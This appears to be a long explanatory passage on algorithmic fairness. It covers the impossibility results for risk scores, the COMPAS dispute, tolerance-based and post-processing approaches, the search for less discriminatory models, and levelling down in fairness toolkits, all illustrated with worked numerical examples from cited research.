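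Chouldechova's paper describes the harm in both ways. Suppose the court detains everyone the program flags for 100 days and releases everyone else. With the old program, people without the property spend an average of 30 days in detention in group A and 7.5 days in group B. With the new one, they spend 5 days and 1.25 days. The average difference has fallen from 22.5 days to 3.75, but a person without the property in group A is still four times as likely to be detained as one in group B.

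Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, extend the case for the gap. They studied scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily within each group. They added up the gaps in calibration and in the two kinds of balance, giving more weight to gaps that involve many people from both groups. For a yes-or-no outcome, they proved that

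total gap = mean squared error × difference in group share

The *mean squared error* is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the person has the property and 0 if not. The *difference in group share* is how much more common one group is among people with the property than among people without it. Kleinberg's theorem follows because, when base rates are unequal, the total can be zero only if the error is zero. In the example above, the total is 79% lower with the new program. However, opposite gaps can cancel out in the total, so a low total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small.

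Other researchers and some laws use ratios. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) studies the ratio between the groups' risks instead of the more common absolute gap. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment law, an employer's selection rates are evidence of discrimination if one group's rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) notes that this rule has become a general convention in fairness research.

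A ratio also depends on whether we count the harm or the benefit. Suppose a regulator applied the 80% mark to the court's program, looking only at people without the property. The old program correctly cleared 70% of them in group A and 92.5% in group B, a ratio of 0.76, so it would fail. The new one clears 95% and 98.75%, a ratio of 0.96, so it would pass. But under both programs, the rate of false flags in group A is four times the rate in group B. The choice between these comparisons is a hidden parameter if a company reports only the one that makes its program look better.

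Both measures have merit. The gap reflects how much extra harm people in group A face, and the new program is an improvement for the 125 people it spares from a false flag. The ratio shows how the remaining harm falls on the two groups. If the harm is as serious as wrongful detention, group A can reasonably complain that its members still run four times the risk. But the court could make the ratio equal by falsely flagging 30 more people in group B, which would help nobody in group A. It is better to publish the false positive rates themselves, since readers can calculate either measure from them.

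### How close to perfect can prediction get?

Perfect prediction is the exception that engineers can work towards. Their chances are best when the answer already exists, as when a phone checks whether a face is its owner's. More data or a better camera can make errors there very rare. But whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years depends partly on things that haven't happened yet, such as whether he loses his job or where the police decide to patrol.

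COMPAS was far from perfect. According to Northpointe's own analysis, given one defendant who had a new arrest and one who didn't, it scored the first higher about 70% of the time. A coin toss would pick the right defendant 50% of the time.

Research on other life outcomes suggests that this problem is common. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tried to predict 484 outcomes for children at age 15, such as household income and whether the child's school had ever suspended or expelled them. They used data collected from birth to age nine in a long-running survey of children born in large American cities, and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Most outcomes were not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, the best models usually did little better than an extremely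 simple benchmark. In an earlier competition using the same survey, hundreds of researchers tried to predict six outcomes, and the best entries only modestly outperformed a four-variable model.

Such outcomes may still be predictable in principle. Cantrell and colleagues used data on 2,121 families and standard methods from widely available software. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that the low scores in the earlier competition support only the narrower conclusion that predictions will probably be poor with the data researchers typically have. More families or more informative questions might improve them. Yan and Rahal (2024) go further in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, arguing that we can never know how close we are to the limit. An error that is unavoidable with the information available might be avoidable if someone later collects more.

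But collecting more information can reduce privacy. If a court could read defendants' messages and track their phones, it might predict new arrests more accurately and so have smaller gaps in its error rates. A report that covered only accuracy and fairness would show this improvement but not the defendants' loss of privacy.

### What would make base rates equal?

A score could also, in principle, satisfy all three conditions if the groups were arrested at the same rate. Better schools, jobs or policing might bring the rates closer together, but the people who design risk scores don't control these things.

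The base rate can depend partly on a court's rule, because someone who knows that the court will check on him may decide not to commit a crime. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that when people respond in this way, a rule can achieve equal error rates and equal predictive values together, even if the groups start out in very different circumstances. This is consistent with Chouldechova's identity. If both groups have the same PPV, FNR and FPR, and the program makes some false flags, their base rates must be the same too, so the rule has to change people's behaviour until the base rates match. A real court would need to know a lot about how each group responds, and it might have to threaten or reward the groups differently.

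The base rate also depends on what people decide to count. ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. By this definition, 45% of defendants in its main sample reoffended. In its sample for violent crime, only 16% did. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in how the journalists had processed the data, and correcting it lowered the 45% figure to 36%. The correction also changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

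Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime. Chouldechova points out that American police solved 46% of reported violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. This matters for fairness if the police catch offenders from one group more often. If 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, but the police arrest 60% of the reoffenders in one group and 40% in the other, the recorded base rates would be 24% and 16%. A score could then satisfy all three conditions for reoffending but not for arrests, and a court with only arrest records could not confirm that the score satisfied them for reoffending.

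Arrest records may not always exaggerate the difference in offending between Black and white people. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined almost 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. For robbery and assault, police generally arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders. This was largely because arrests were less common in places where more of the offenders were Black, perhaps because those places received fewer police resources or because residents trusted the police less. For murder and rape, the shares were similar within each state. But there is ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences. A score that predicts any new arrest combines these patterns, so the real difference in offending could be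 larger or smaller than the recorded one.

Engineers can make the base rates in a dataset equal by leaving out some records or repeating others, but this doesn't change the people in the records. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a 2026 study in which Sariola and colleagues tried this with hiring data. The groups appeared to reach parity by the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers checked the result against data from an audit study. In audit studies, researchers typically send employers matched applications to test for discrimination.

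## Do looser or different definitions of fairness escape the theorem?

The theorem on risk scores concerns exact equality. A court's program with false positive rates of 10% for one group and 10.1% for another fails the test, though few people would call it unfair for that reason. Some researchers therefore accept small differences between groups, or apply one fairness criterion to the scores and another to the decisions based on them. Others deny that fairness requires all of these equalities, or want to change what happens to people who get a high score.

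### Allowing small differences

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) say in *The Possibility of Fairness* that people who build these programs rarely insist on exact equality in practice. The researchers let the groups' false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values (PPVs) differ by up to some *tolerance*. They then divided each measure into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations of values that fit Chouldechova's formula. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained even when the base rates differed by almost 20 points.

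Suppose two groups have base rates of 30% and 25%, and a program has a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30% for both. The formula gives these false positive rates:

First group: 0.30/0.70 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.70 = 12.9%

Second group: 0.25/0.75 × 0.30/0.70 × 0.70 = 10%

The difference is 2.9 points, so the program passes a five-point test on all three measures. But for every 100,000 people without the property in each group, it wrongly flags about 2,860 more in the first group than in the second. That may be acceptable if a flag means an official reads a form twice, but much less so if it means a month in jail. Choosing the tolerance involves this value judgement, and a company hides that judgement if it announces that its program meets three definitions of fairness without saying how closely.

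It also matters whether the tolerance is set as a difference or a ratio. In their experiments, Bell and colleagues required the ratio between groups to lie between 0.8 and 1.2. They pointed out that false positive rates of 0.2% and 4% would pass a test that allows a gap of five percentage points, although one is 20 times the other. The program above fails the ratio test, because 12.9% is 1.29 times 10%. Its designer could make it pass just by wrongly flagging more people in the second group.

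A loose tolerance can even make a test meaningless. Bell and colleagues derived a formula for a version of the problem that uses accuracy instead of PPV. If *t* is the tolerance and *d* is the difference in base rates, the share of all possible pairs of error rates at which a program could pass is

4*t*/*d* − 4*t*²/*d*²

When the base rates differ by 20 percentage points, 19% of the pairs of error rates pass the test with a tolerance of one point, and 75% pass with a tolerance of five points. With a tolerance of ten points, every pair passes.

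These results seem to contradict the finding in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can come close to all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But "nearly" is looser than it sounds. Suppose the conditions hold to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(ε), or people with the property have an average score of at least 1 − *f*(ε), where

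*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

| Relative error allowed (ε) | Largest difference in base rates that the theorem permits without nearly perfect prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 points |
| 1% | 10.5 points |
| 5% | 32 points |

With an allowance of 5%, the theorem doesn't rule out base rates as different as 50% and 20%, though it doesn't guarantee that a suitable score exists for them. Elzayn and Goldin's identity also suggests that the conflict fades gradually. For two groups of equal size with base rates of 50% and 20%, the total gap is 0.33 times the score's mean squared error. For base rates of 30% and 25%, it is only 0.06 times the error. So Bell and colleagues are right that the conflict can be too small to worry about, but someone has to decide what counts as small.

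Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, built a tool for finding such compromises. It sorts people into bins by score, then randomly moves some to other bins, with probabilities that depend on their group. It looks for the smallest changes that bring differences between groups within tolerance for error rates, what a score means, and the share of each group in each bin. Hsu and colleagues hope to spare practitioners the hard choice of a single definition, but practitioners still have to set a tolerance for each definition and limit how far the tool may move people. The tool is an improvement if they publish these settings, because others can then dispute them.

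### When places are limited

Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets, which covered Ukrainian school-leaving exams, students at two Portuguese schools, bank customers in Taiwan, patients at a hospital in Bangladesh, and an American census survey. They made 32 comparisons, each between groups defined by a trait such as sex, race or education. In 29 of these, a selection could pass the ratio test on all three measures for at least one number of places.

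| Prediction | Base rates | Share of people it was possible to select fairly |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exam result, Ukraine | 31% for both sexes | Any |
| Long commute, United States | 49% to 69%, depending on race | 5% to 55% |
| Diabetes, Bangladesh | 90% for women, 45% for men | 5% to 10% |
| German exam result, Ukraine | 27% in rural areas, 9% in urban areas | None |

To make these selections, the researchers gave an optimization program the true outcomes and had it choose people directly, instead of using a trained model. They had it get about 30% of the choices wrong to imitate an imperfect model. The experiments therefore show that fair selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open whether anyone could find them before knowing the outcomes.

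Fair selections were often easier to find when there were fewer places. Bell and colleagues explain that a program with few places can take only the people with the highest risk, so a larger share of its flags are correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because they capped that share (the PPV) at 70% however many places there were. A program with few places also misses almost everybody who needs one, so every group's false negative rate is close to 100% and the rates differ little between groups.

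| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the illness | 600 | 300 |
| People without the illness | 400 | 700 |
| Correct flags | 28 | 49 |
| False flags | 12 | 21 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 3% | 3% |
| False negative rate | 95% | 84% |

This selection passes the ratio test on all three measures. But the clinic finds 5% of the sick people in group A and 16% of those in group B, so a sick person in group B is 3.5 times as likely to get a place. If the clinic had five times as many places and divided them in the same way, the false negative rates would be 77% in group A and 18% in group B, and the selection would clearly fail the test. When places are scarce, the disparity is harder to see in the share of sick people the clinic misses than in the share it finds.

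### One condition for the scores and another for the decisions

A court could ask for calibrated scores and for equal error rates in the yes-or-no decisions it bases on them, such as flagging everyone who scores above 50%. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) prove in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that this is often possible even when base rates differ.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the property | 500 | 200 |
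| People without the property | 500 | 800 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| False flags | 50 | 80 |
| Score of each flagged person | 89% | 67% |
| Score of everyone else | 18% | 5% |

The false positive rate is 10% and the false negative rate is 20% in both groups. The scores are also calibrated, because each of the four equals the share of people given that score who have the property, such as 89% for flagged people in group A. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires people without the property to have the same *average* score in both groups. Here those averages are 25% and 11%. Reich and Vijaykumar require only that the same share of people without the property score above the cutoff in each group.

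The disparity is now in the predictive values, since one flag in three is wrong in group B but only one in nine in group A. The arrangement also depends on the cutoff. If the court raised it to 70%, it would flag nobody in group B and miss all 200 people in that group who have the property. In general, the method works only if each group's flags are correct at least as often as the cutoff requires. Reich and Vijaykumar can adapt it to a range of cutoffs, but this leaves fewer solutions and makes the scores less accurate.

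On the COMPAS scores from Broward County, with a cutoff of 54%, the method removed the difference in error rates between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated. However, it makes some adjustments at random, so two defendants with the same original score can receive different new ones.

In one simulation, a lender approved loans only for people who were very likely to pay their bills. Before the adjustment, it approved 80% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66% of those with less. Afterwards it approved 73% of each, and its losses from bad decisions rose by about 3%. When sensitive information was hidden from the model instead, a common alternative, the lender approved only 60% and 52%, and its losses were higher still. The method is therefore clearly better than hiding the information, both for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in each group,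 but compared with using all the information, it takes loans away from some creditworthy people with more education and gives them to others with less.

### Making one group's predictions worse

Some courts may care about the scores themselves, for instance because each judge uses a different cutoff. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) found that such a court can keep its scores calibrated and still equalize one measure of error between groups, such as the average score of people without the property, but not two different measures.

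Their method picks people at random from the group with the lower error rate and replaces their scores with the group's base rate. Suppose people without the property have an average score of 15% in group A and 10% in group B, and the base rates are 30% and 20%. If everyone in group B got a score of 20%, the average for people without the property would rise from 10% to 20%. The court needs only half of that increase to reach 15%, so it ignores what it knows about a randomly chosen half of group B and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores remain calibrated because 20% of the people in that half have the property.

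The court has met its condition without helping anyone in group A. It has also widened the other disparity, the gap in average scores between people with the property in each group. Those averages were originally 65% in group A and 60% in group B, but group B's is now 40%. Pleiss and colleagues similarly criticize their own method for making predictions strictly worse for one group and for deciding by chance whose information to ignore. But they prove that no other method can keep the scores calibrated and equalize the cost with fewer errors, unless someone first improves the predictions for the group with the higher cost.

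When they tried to equalize the average scores of Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data who were not rearrested, they found no solution. Even giving every white defendant the base rate as a score would not have raised the white average to the Black one. Reich and Vijaykumar succeeded with scores from the same program because they equalized decisions at a single cutoff, a weaker condition. So whether COMPAS can be both calibrated and equal in its errors depends on whether we count an error whenever the score is too high or only when the court acts on it.

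### Does fairness require all of these conditions?

If fairness doesn't require some of the conditions, a program can violate them without being unfair. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden lists eleven proposed statistical criteria and argues that fairness requires none of them, except perhaps calibration.

Hedden's argument uses coin flips. In a simplified version, each of 200 people holds a coin labeled with its chance of landing heads. In room A, 50 coins have a 90% chance and 50 have a 10% chance. In room B, 50 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. Nobody could make better predictions, and the program ignores which room a person is in, so it seems perfectly fair. Half the coins in each room should land heads, so even the base rates are equal. But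 among the coins that land tails, the program wrongly predicts heads for 10% in room A and 40% in room B. Hedden designs his own case so that a fair program violates all ten of the other criteria at once.

The example shows that unequal error rates don't prove a program is unfair, since one group may just be harder to predict. Hedden accepts that they can still be evidence of unfairness. He also separates predictions from decisions, so a court could use a fair score unfairly.

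Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply that people are not like coins. Hertweck (2023), *People are not coins*, summarizes their paper. The label on a coin describes that coin, while a court uses data about similar people to predict what a defendant will do. They think this difference is morally important, so a criterion that doesn't matter for coins may matter for defendants. The difference also makes the source of the errors harder to judge. The coins in room B are unpredictable by nature, but a group of defendants may be hard to predict because nobody collected the right information about them.

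Calibration is also a weak safeguard on its own. Suppose a lender scores every applicant by their neighbourhood's average repayment rate and ignores their income. The scores are calibrated, but the lender may refuse a reliable applicant because of her neighbours. In a talk described in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the researcher Sharad Goel warns that calibration does little to guarantee fair decisions. He adds that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is supposed to protect. Hedden can agree with both points, because he says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness.

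Other philosophers want to revise the criteria. Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, argues that modified versions of equal error rates and equal predictive values are always compatible. That would end the formal conflict, but a defendant who objected to the original disparity might not think the modified criteria address his complaint. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, regardless of traits such as race. To apply this to a court, we have to say what justifies detention. If it is what a defendant would actually do, people who would not reoffend should all face the same risk of being wrongly flagged as likely to reoffend, as ProPublica wanted. If it is the risk the court can assess at the time, Northpointe's defence looks much stronger.

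### Changing the decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), the legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green argues that the dilemma looks inescapable because researchers study one decision and treat everything around it as fixed. A government could instead reduce the inequality that produces different base rates, or the harm that follows a high score.

In the earlier example, a court imposed 100 days of detention on everyone it flagged, and people without the property were detained for an average of 30 days in group A and 7.5 days in group B. Suppose the court instead asks each flagged defendant to spend an hour with a support worker, who arranges reminders and transport for the hearing. With the same flags, the averages fall to 18 minutes and 4.5 minutes. The ratio is still 4 to 1 and the theorem still applies, but the difference between the groups is now 13.5 minutes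 instead of 22.5 days.

Under the new policy, someone has to pay the support workers, and some of the people whom the court would have detained may commit crimes after their release. If support prevents as many crimes as detention did, the policy could come close to removing the tradeoff for the court. Otherwise some of the burden moves to the victims, whom comparisons of error rates between defendants leave out. Finding out whether support works that well would take a trial of the policy rather than work on the score's design.

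In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) also wants researchers to study institutions as a whole. He asks whether it would be just to use COMPAS even if it showed no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing someone for a crime he hasn't committed, or to a score that he can't easily challenge. Similarly, hiring software could have equal error rates for every group and still fail to predict job performance. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias tests, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent researchers check whether its products predict job performance. One video interview tool gave the same candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf behind her.

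The measures can still be useful. Narayanan treats them as diagnostics that can reveal a problem in an institution, and he credits campaigners against biased algorithms with forcing some companies and governments to make changes. He also admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements to algorithms delay deeper reforms, and that movements to reform institutions have a mixed record. Even after reform, some decisions will remain. A city like Amsterdam, which can investigate only some welfare applications, can treat the people it investigates more gently, but it still has to choose which applications to investigate.

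## Can a model be made fairer at no cost in accuracy?

People who can't satisfy every definition of fairness at once can still choose one, and often they can satisfy it without losing any accuracy. Developers usually search for an accurate model without checking whether another, just as accurate, would treat groups more equally. The owners of many models in use can therefore reduce a disparity between groups before they have to give up any accuracy.

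### Equally accurate models

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a lender for loans, and 60 of the men and 50 of the women would repay. The lender has trained two models.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved men who would repay | 55 | 50 |
| Approved men who would default | 15 | 10 |
| Approved women who would repay | 35 | 40 |
| Approved women who would default | 5 | 10 |
| Approval rate for men | 70% | 60% |
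| Approval rate for women | 40% | 50% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

With either model the lender makes 110 loans and 90 borrowers repay, so its profits should be about the same. But the gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points with Model 1 and only 10 with Model 2. A lender that trained only Model 1 might wrongly conclude that accuracy required the larger gap.

Researchers use the term *model multiplicity* when many different models are equally accurate at the same task. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that an imperfect model's errors can be spread over a population in many ways without changing their number. Ten models that each misjudge a different one of ten applicants are all 90% accurate. Developers produce this variety without trying to, because the result of training depends on which records they sample,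 which facts about people they include, and even the random numbers the software starts from.

Under American law, a lender, employer or landlord can be liable for a policy that puts a group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The firm can defend the policy by showing that it meets a legitimate business need, but it can still lose if the person suing identifies an alternative that would meet the need with less disparity. When the policy is a model, researchers call this alternative a *less discriminatory algorithm*. Black and colleagues argue that firms should have to look for one before they use a model, since they have the data and already compare many models for accuracy. A rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the expertise.

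### How large a gap does accuracy require?

The lender might reply that some gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model would approve 60% of the men and 50% of the women. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out when this defence holds. The cheapest way to make a perfect model's approval rates equal is to refuse 10 men who would repay, or to approve 10 women who would default. Either change causes 10 errors among 200 people, which leaves an accuracy of 95%. If both kinds of error count equally, their theorem says that the highest accuracy possible with equal approval rates is

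1 − (smaller group's share of the population) × (difference in base rates)

For any model less accurate than this limit, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and has no gap between groups. Most real models are far below the limit. By ProPublica's counts, COMPAS was right about 65% of the defendants in Broward County, while the formula gives a limit of 95% for flagging equal shares of Black and white defendants.

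However, the theorem covers every possible set of decisions, including ones that a court could make only if it already knew who would reoffend. It shows that a fairer alternative exists, but not that anyone could build one from the information they have.

Finding the best alternative is also computationally hard. Suppose the lender sorts applicants into 50 types by income, occupation and so on, and must approve or refuse each type as a whole. The lender then has more than a quadrillion possible policies. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a fairer policy without losing performance is *NP-hard*, which means that a method for solving every case quickly would also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems. Nobody knows such a method. Their proof uses one problem from this family, that of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to exactly a given total.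 The lender's problem is similar, because approving each type of applicant moves the gap up or down by some amount, and the lender wants these amounts to cancel out.

Finding the very best policy is hard, but Laufer and colleagues also prove that a lender with full information about the population can quickly get as close as it likes to the smallest possible gap. If the law requires a firm to adopt an alternative only when the improvement is significant, a firm this close to the minimum is unlikely to have to switch to another model.

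### Searching by retraining

A real lender has only a sample of past applicants, and a model can look good on that sample without being good. Laufer and colleagues give the absurd example of a rule that approves only the past applicants who repaid, but approves every new applicant. It has perfect accuracy on the old data and no gap on the new data, yet it is useless. The lender therefore has to test a fairer model on people whose data wasn't used to train or choose it, because the apparent improvement may be due to chance or to someone gaming the measurements.

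The simplest search is to train the same kind of model many times with small random changes and keep the one with the smallest gap between groups. Laufer and colleagues did this with a dataset used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. They chose the best of 100 models on one part of the data and tested it on another. The gap in selection rates fell by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Performance improved for one type but got worse for another. On a smaller set of German credit records, where the gap was already tiny, they found no reliable improvement. The model they chose was the fairest of the 100 on the test data only about 1% of the time, no more often than if they had chosen at random.

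In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, training about four million models to predict income, employment and mortgage lending. When they retrained the same kind of model on similar data, the gap in selection rates often differed by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. So a lender could usually choose one of the fairest models and lose very little accuracy. The main exception was one type of mortgage model, where choosing the very fairest could lower accuracy by about 5%.

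Some firms object that such a search could go on forever. Hays and colleagues answer with a rule for when to stop. The expected gain from training one more model cannot exceed the chance that it beats the best one so far, multiplied by the best model's gap, since a gap can't fall below zero. After *t* models, they can say with 95% confidence that this chance is at most

1 − (20(*t* − 1) + 1)<sup>−1/(*t* − 1)</sup>

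This is 7.4% after 100 models, so if the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, one more model should reduce it by at most 0.74 points on average. After 1,000 models, the limit is 0.1 points. The rule is cautious, and gains in the experiments shrank sooner than it requires. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Computing power was not much of an obstacle, as Hays and colleagues estimate that training all four million models on rented computers would cost about $165.

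These models were small, though, and each experiment used a sample of 3,000 people, whereas a large lender may have records on millions. Hays and colleagues expect that models trained on more data would differ less from one another, so retraining might achieve less and cost more. A lender can also search more widely for a fairer model. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing different types of model before adjusting any one of them. They also report that in earlier work on mortgages, building fairness into training let them reduce racial disparities in loan approvals by 13% without losing accuracy.

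Firms and their critics can still disagree about what counts as equal accuracy. Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then tried other combinations of inputs and settings and found several models with smaller disparities. Their performance was within the margin of uncertainty around the original model's, so the monitor considered them just as good. Upstart objected that the alternative would make its models too inaccurate, and it rejected the monitor's approach. Whether Upstart had to give up accuracy for fairness therefore depended on how wide a margin was used to treat two models as equally accurate.

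### Four public programmes

Some of the best evidence that a model can be made fairer with little loss of accuracy comes from programmes that have to choose whom to help. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four cases in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*. A county in Kansas wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose had to decide which apartment buildings to inspect first, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find students likely to drop out. The fourth case used public data from an American website where teachers raise money for classroom projects.

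Rodolfa and colleagues measured fairness by *recall*, the share of people in need whom the model identifies. Before adjustment, recall in the Kansas models was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the disparity among students in El Salvador was as large as 250%. The researchers then used older data to choose a separate threshold for each group, so that recall was equal across groups and the total number of places stayed the same. When they tested these thresholds on a later period, the disparities shrank substantially, and the share of places that went to people who needed them changed by less than one percentage point in all four cases.

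The loss of accuracy was so small probably because the adjustment mainly affects people near the threshold. Suppose the Kansas county drops 30 white people whose risk of returning to jail is 52% and adds 30 Black people whose risk is 50%. On average, its 500 places will then reach 0.6 fewer people who would have returned to jail, a loss of 0.12 percentage points.

Rodolfa and colleagues give two reasons why this might not work elsewhere. A programme with many places has to go further down the list, where a smaller share of people are in need, so it may have to move its thresholds much further to equalise recall. The loss of accuracy could also be larger if the available data predict one group's needs much less accurately than another's.

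### The cost of fairness in bail

In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) reanalyzed the data from Broward County and found much larger losses. They trained their own model to predict which defendants would be arrested for a violent crime within two years, then used it to compare several rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The safest rule detained the defendants with the highest predicted risk, who included 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants. The other rules minimized violent crime while meeting a fairness constraint.

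| Constraint | Share of detainees whom the safest rule would have released | Estimated increase in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates for Black and white defendants | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of past convictions | 10% | 4% |

The difference comes partly from the starting point. Corbett-Davies and colleagues compared each fair rule with one that already made the best possible use of the risk estimates. They proved that the safest rule applies a single threshold to everyone. To equalize detention rates in Broward County, a court would need a higher threshold for Black defendants than for white ones, so it would release some higher-risk people and detain some lower-risk ones. The safest rule was on the frontier, so any change had to reduce safety. A lender using the first accurate model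 it trained is in a different position, and so is a court that uses COMPAS. The researchers' model predicted violent crime slightly better than COMPAS did, so a court that switched to it could give up some of the added accuracy to make its decisions fairer.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the constraint. The third constraint reduced accuracy least because it allowed detention rates to differ between the races as long as the difference came from past convictions. Someone had to decide that past convictions were a legitimate reason for a disparity and that age, for example, was not. If the researchers had treated every fact in the data as a legitimate reason, the constraint would not have changed any decisions, so it would not have reduced accuracy.

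The settings also differ in the share of people selected. El Salvador had places for 10,000 of about 300,000 students, or 3%, while the court detained 30% of defendants. Rodolfa and colleagues expected fairness to reduce accuracy more in programmes that, like the court, select a larger share.

Part of the contrast also comes from how the two groups of researchers expressed the cost. Suppose that 160 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime if released, and that the safest rule detains 300 people, including 100 of the 160, and releases the other 60. A 9% increase in violent crime would then mean releasing about five more people who would commit a violent crime and detaining about five more who would not. The rule's accuracy would fall by only one percentage point, from 74% to 73%. The same change therefore sounds negligible when expressed as lost accuracy and alarming when expressed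 as added crime. The crime figure is more useful to a court because it describes what happens to people.

### Predicting the right thing

A conflict between fairness and accuracy can also come from training a model to predict the wrong thing. The best-known case is the software described earlier that used the cost of care to measure patients' needs. A model that ranks equally sick patients equally, whatever their access to doctors, will be better at identifying need but worse at predicting costs. An engineer who measured accuracy by costs would report a tradeoff with fairness, even though the fairer model would serve the hospital's purpose better.

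Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem in 2019. They found that correcting the bias would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they later developed a corrected version that was much fairer and more accurate. They studied only one algorithm at one medical centre, so other hospitals may see different results.

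Changing the target doesn't always require new data. Black and colleagues describe how researchers reduced disparities in models trained on American tax records by having them predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether a taxpayer had committed fraud. But if the hospital can give extra care to only 1,000 patients, a better target means that some who would have received it under the old model no longer will. The hospital can justify this because the patients who replace them are sicker.

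### Closing a gap by levelling down

In other cases, some people lose out and nobody benefits. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, criticize *levelling down*, closing a gap by treating the better-served group worse without helping the other group. Their example is software that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose 100 patients in each group will develop the disease, and the hospital scans everyone the software flags.

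| | Cancers found, white patients | Cancers found, Black patients | Gap | Extra scans of healthy people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original software | 90 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Lower threshold for Black patients | 90 | 80 | 10 | 200 |
| The same, with a higher threshold for white patients | 80 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Much lower threshold for Black patients | 90 | 90 | 0 | 700 |

The change in the second row finds 10 more cancers. The third row then closes the gap by missing 10 cancers in white patients, which doesn't help Black patients. The last row closes it by finding more cancers in Black patients, but this requires many more scans.

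A developer can choose the third row without meaning to. Many fairness methods look for the most accurate model that makes recall equal. Compared with the original software, the third row adds 50 errors and the fourth adds 680, so a method that counts all errors equally will select the third. Reclassifying borderline patients adds the fewest errors, because the model is nearly as likely to be wrong as right about them, so such a method flags more of them in one group and fewer in the other. To bring Black patients all the way up to 90, the hospital would also have to scan people whom the model rates as very unlikely to have cancer. But if missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, the fourth row is by far the best of the four, and the third is slightly worse than the original software.

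Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, with minor changes to the Fairlearn code. In each example they report, the software closed the gap between two groups' rates by raising one group's and lowering the other's. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the second group's loss was unnecessary. They also cite an image recognition study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods made recall more equal by lowering it, on average, for every group.

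Developers often report only the difference between groups, so readers can't detect levelling down. The third and fourth rows both have a gap of zero, and a reader needs each group's figure to tell them apart.

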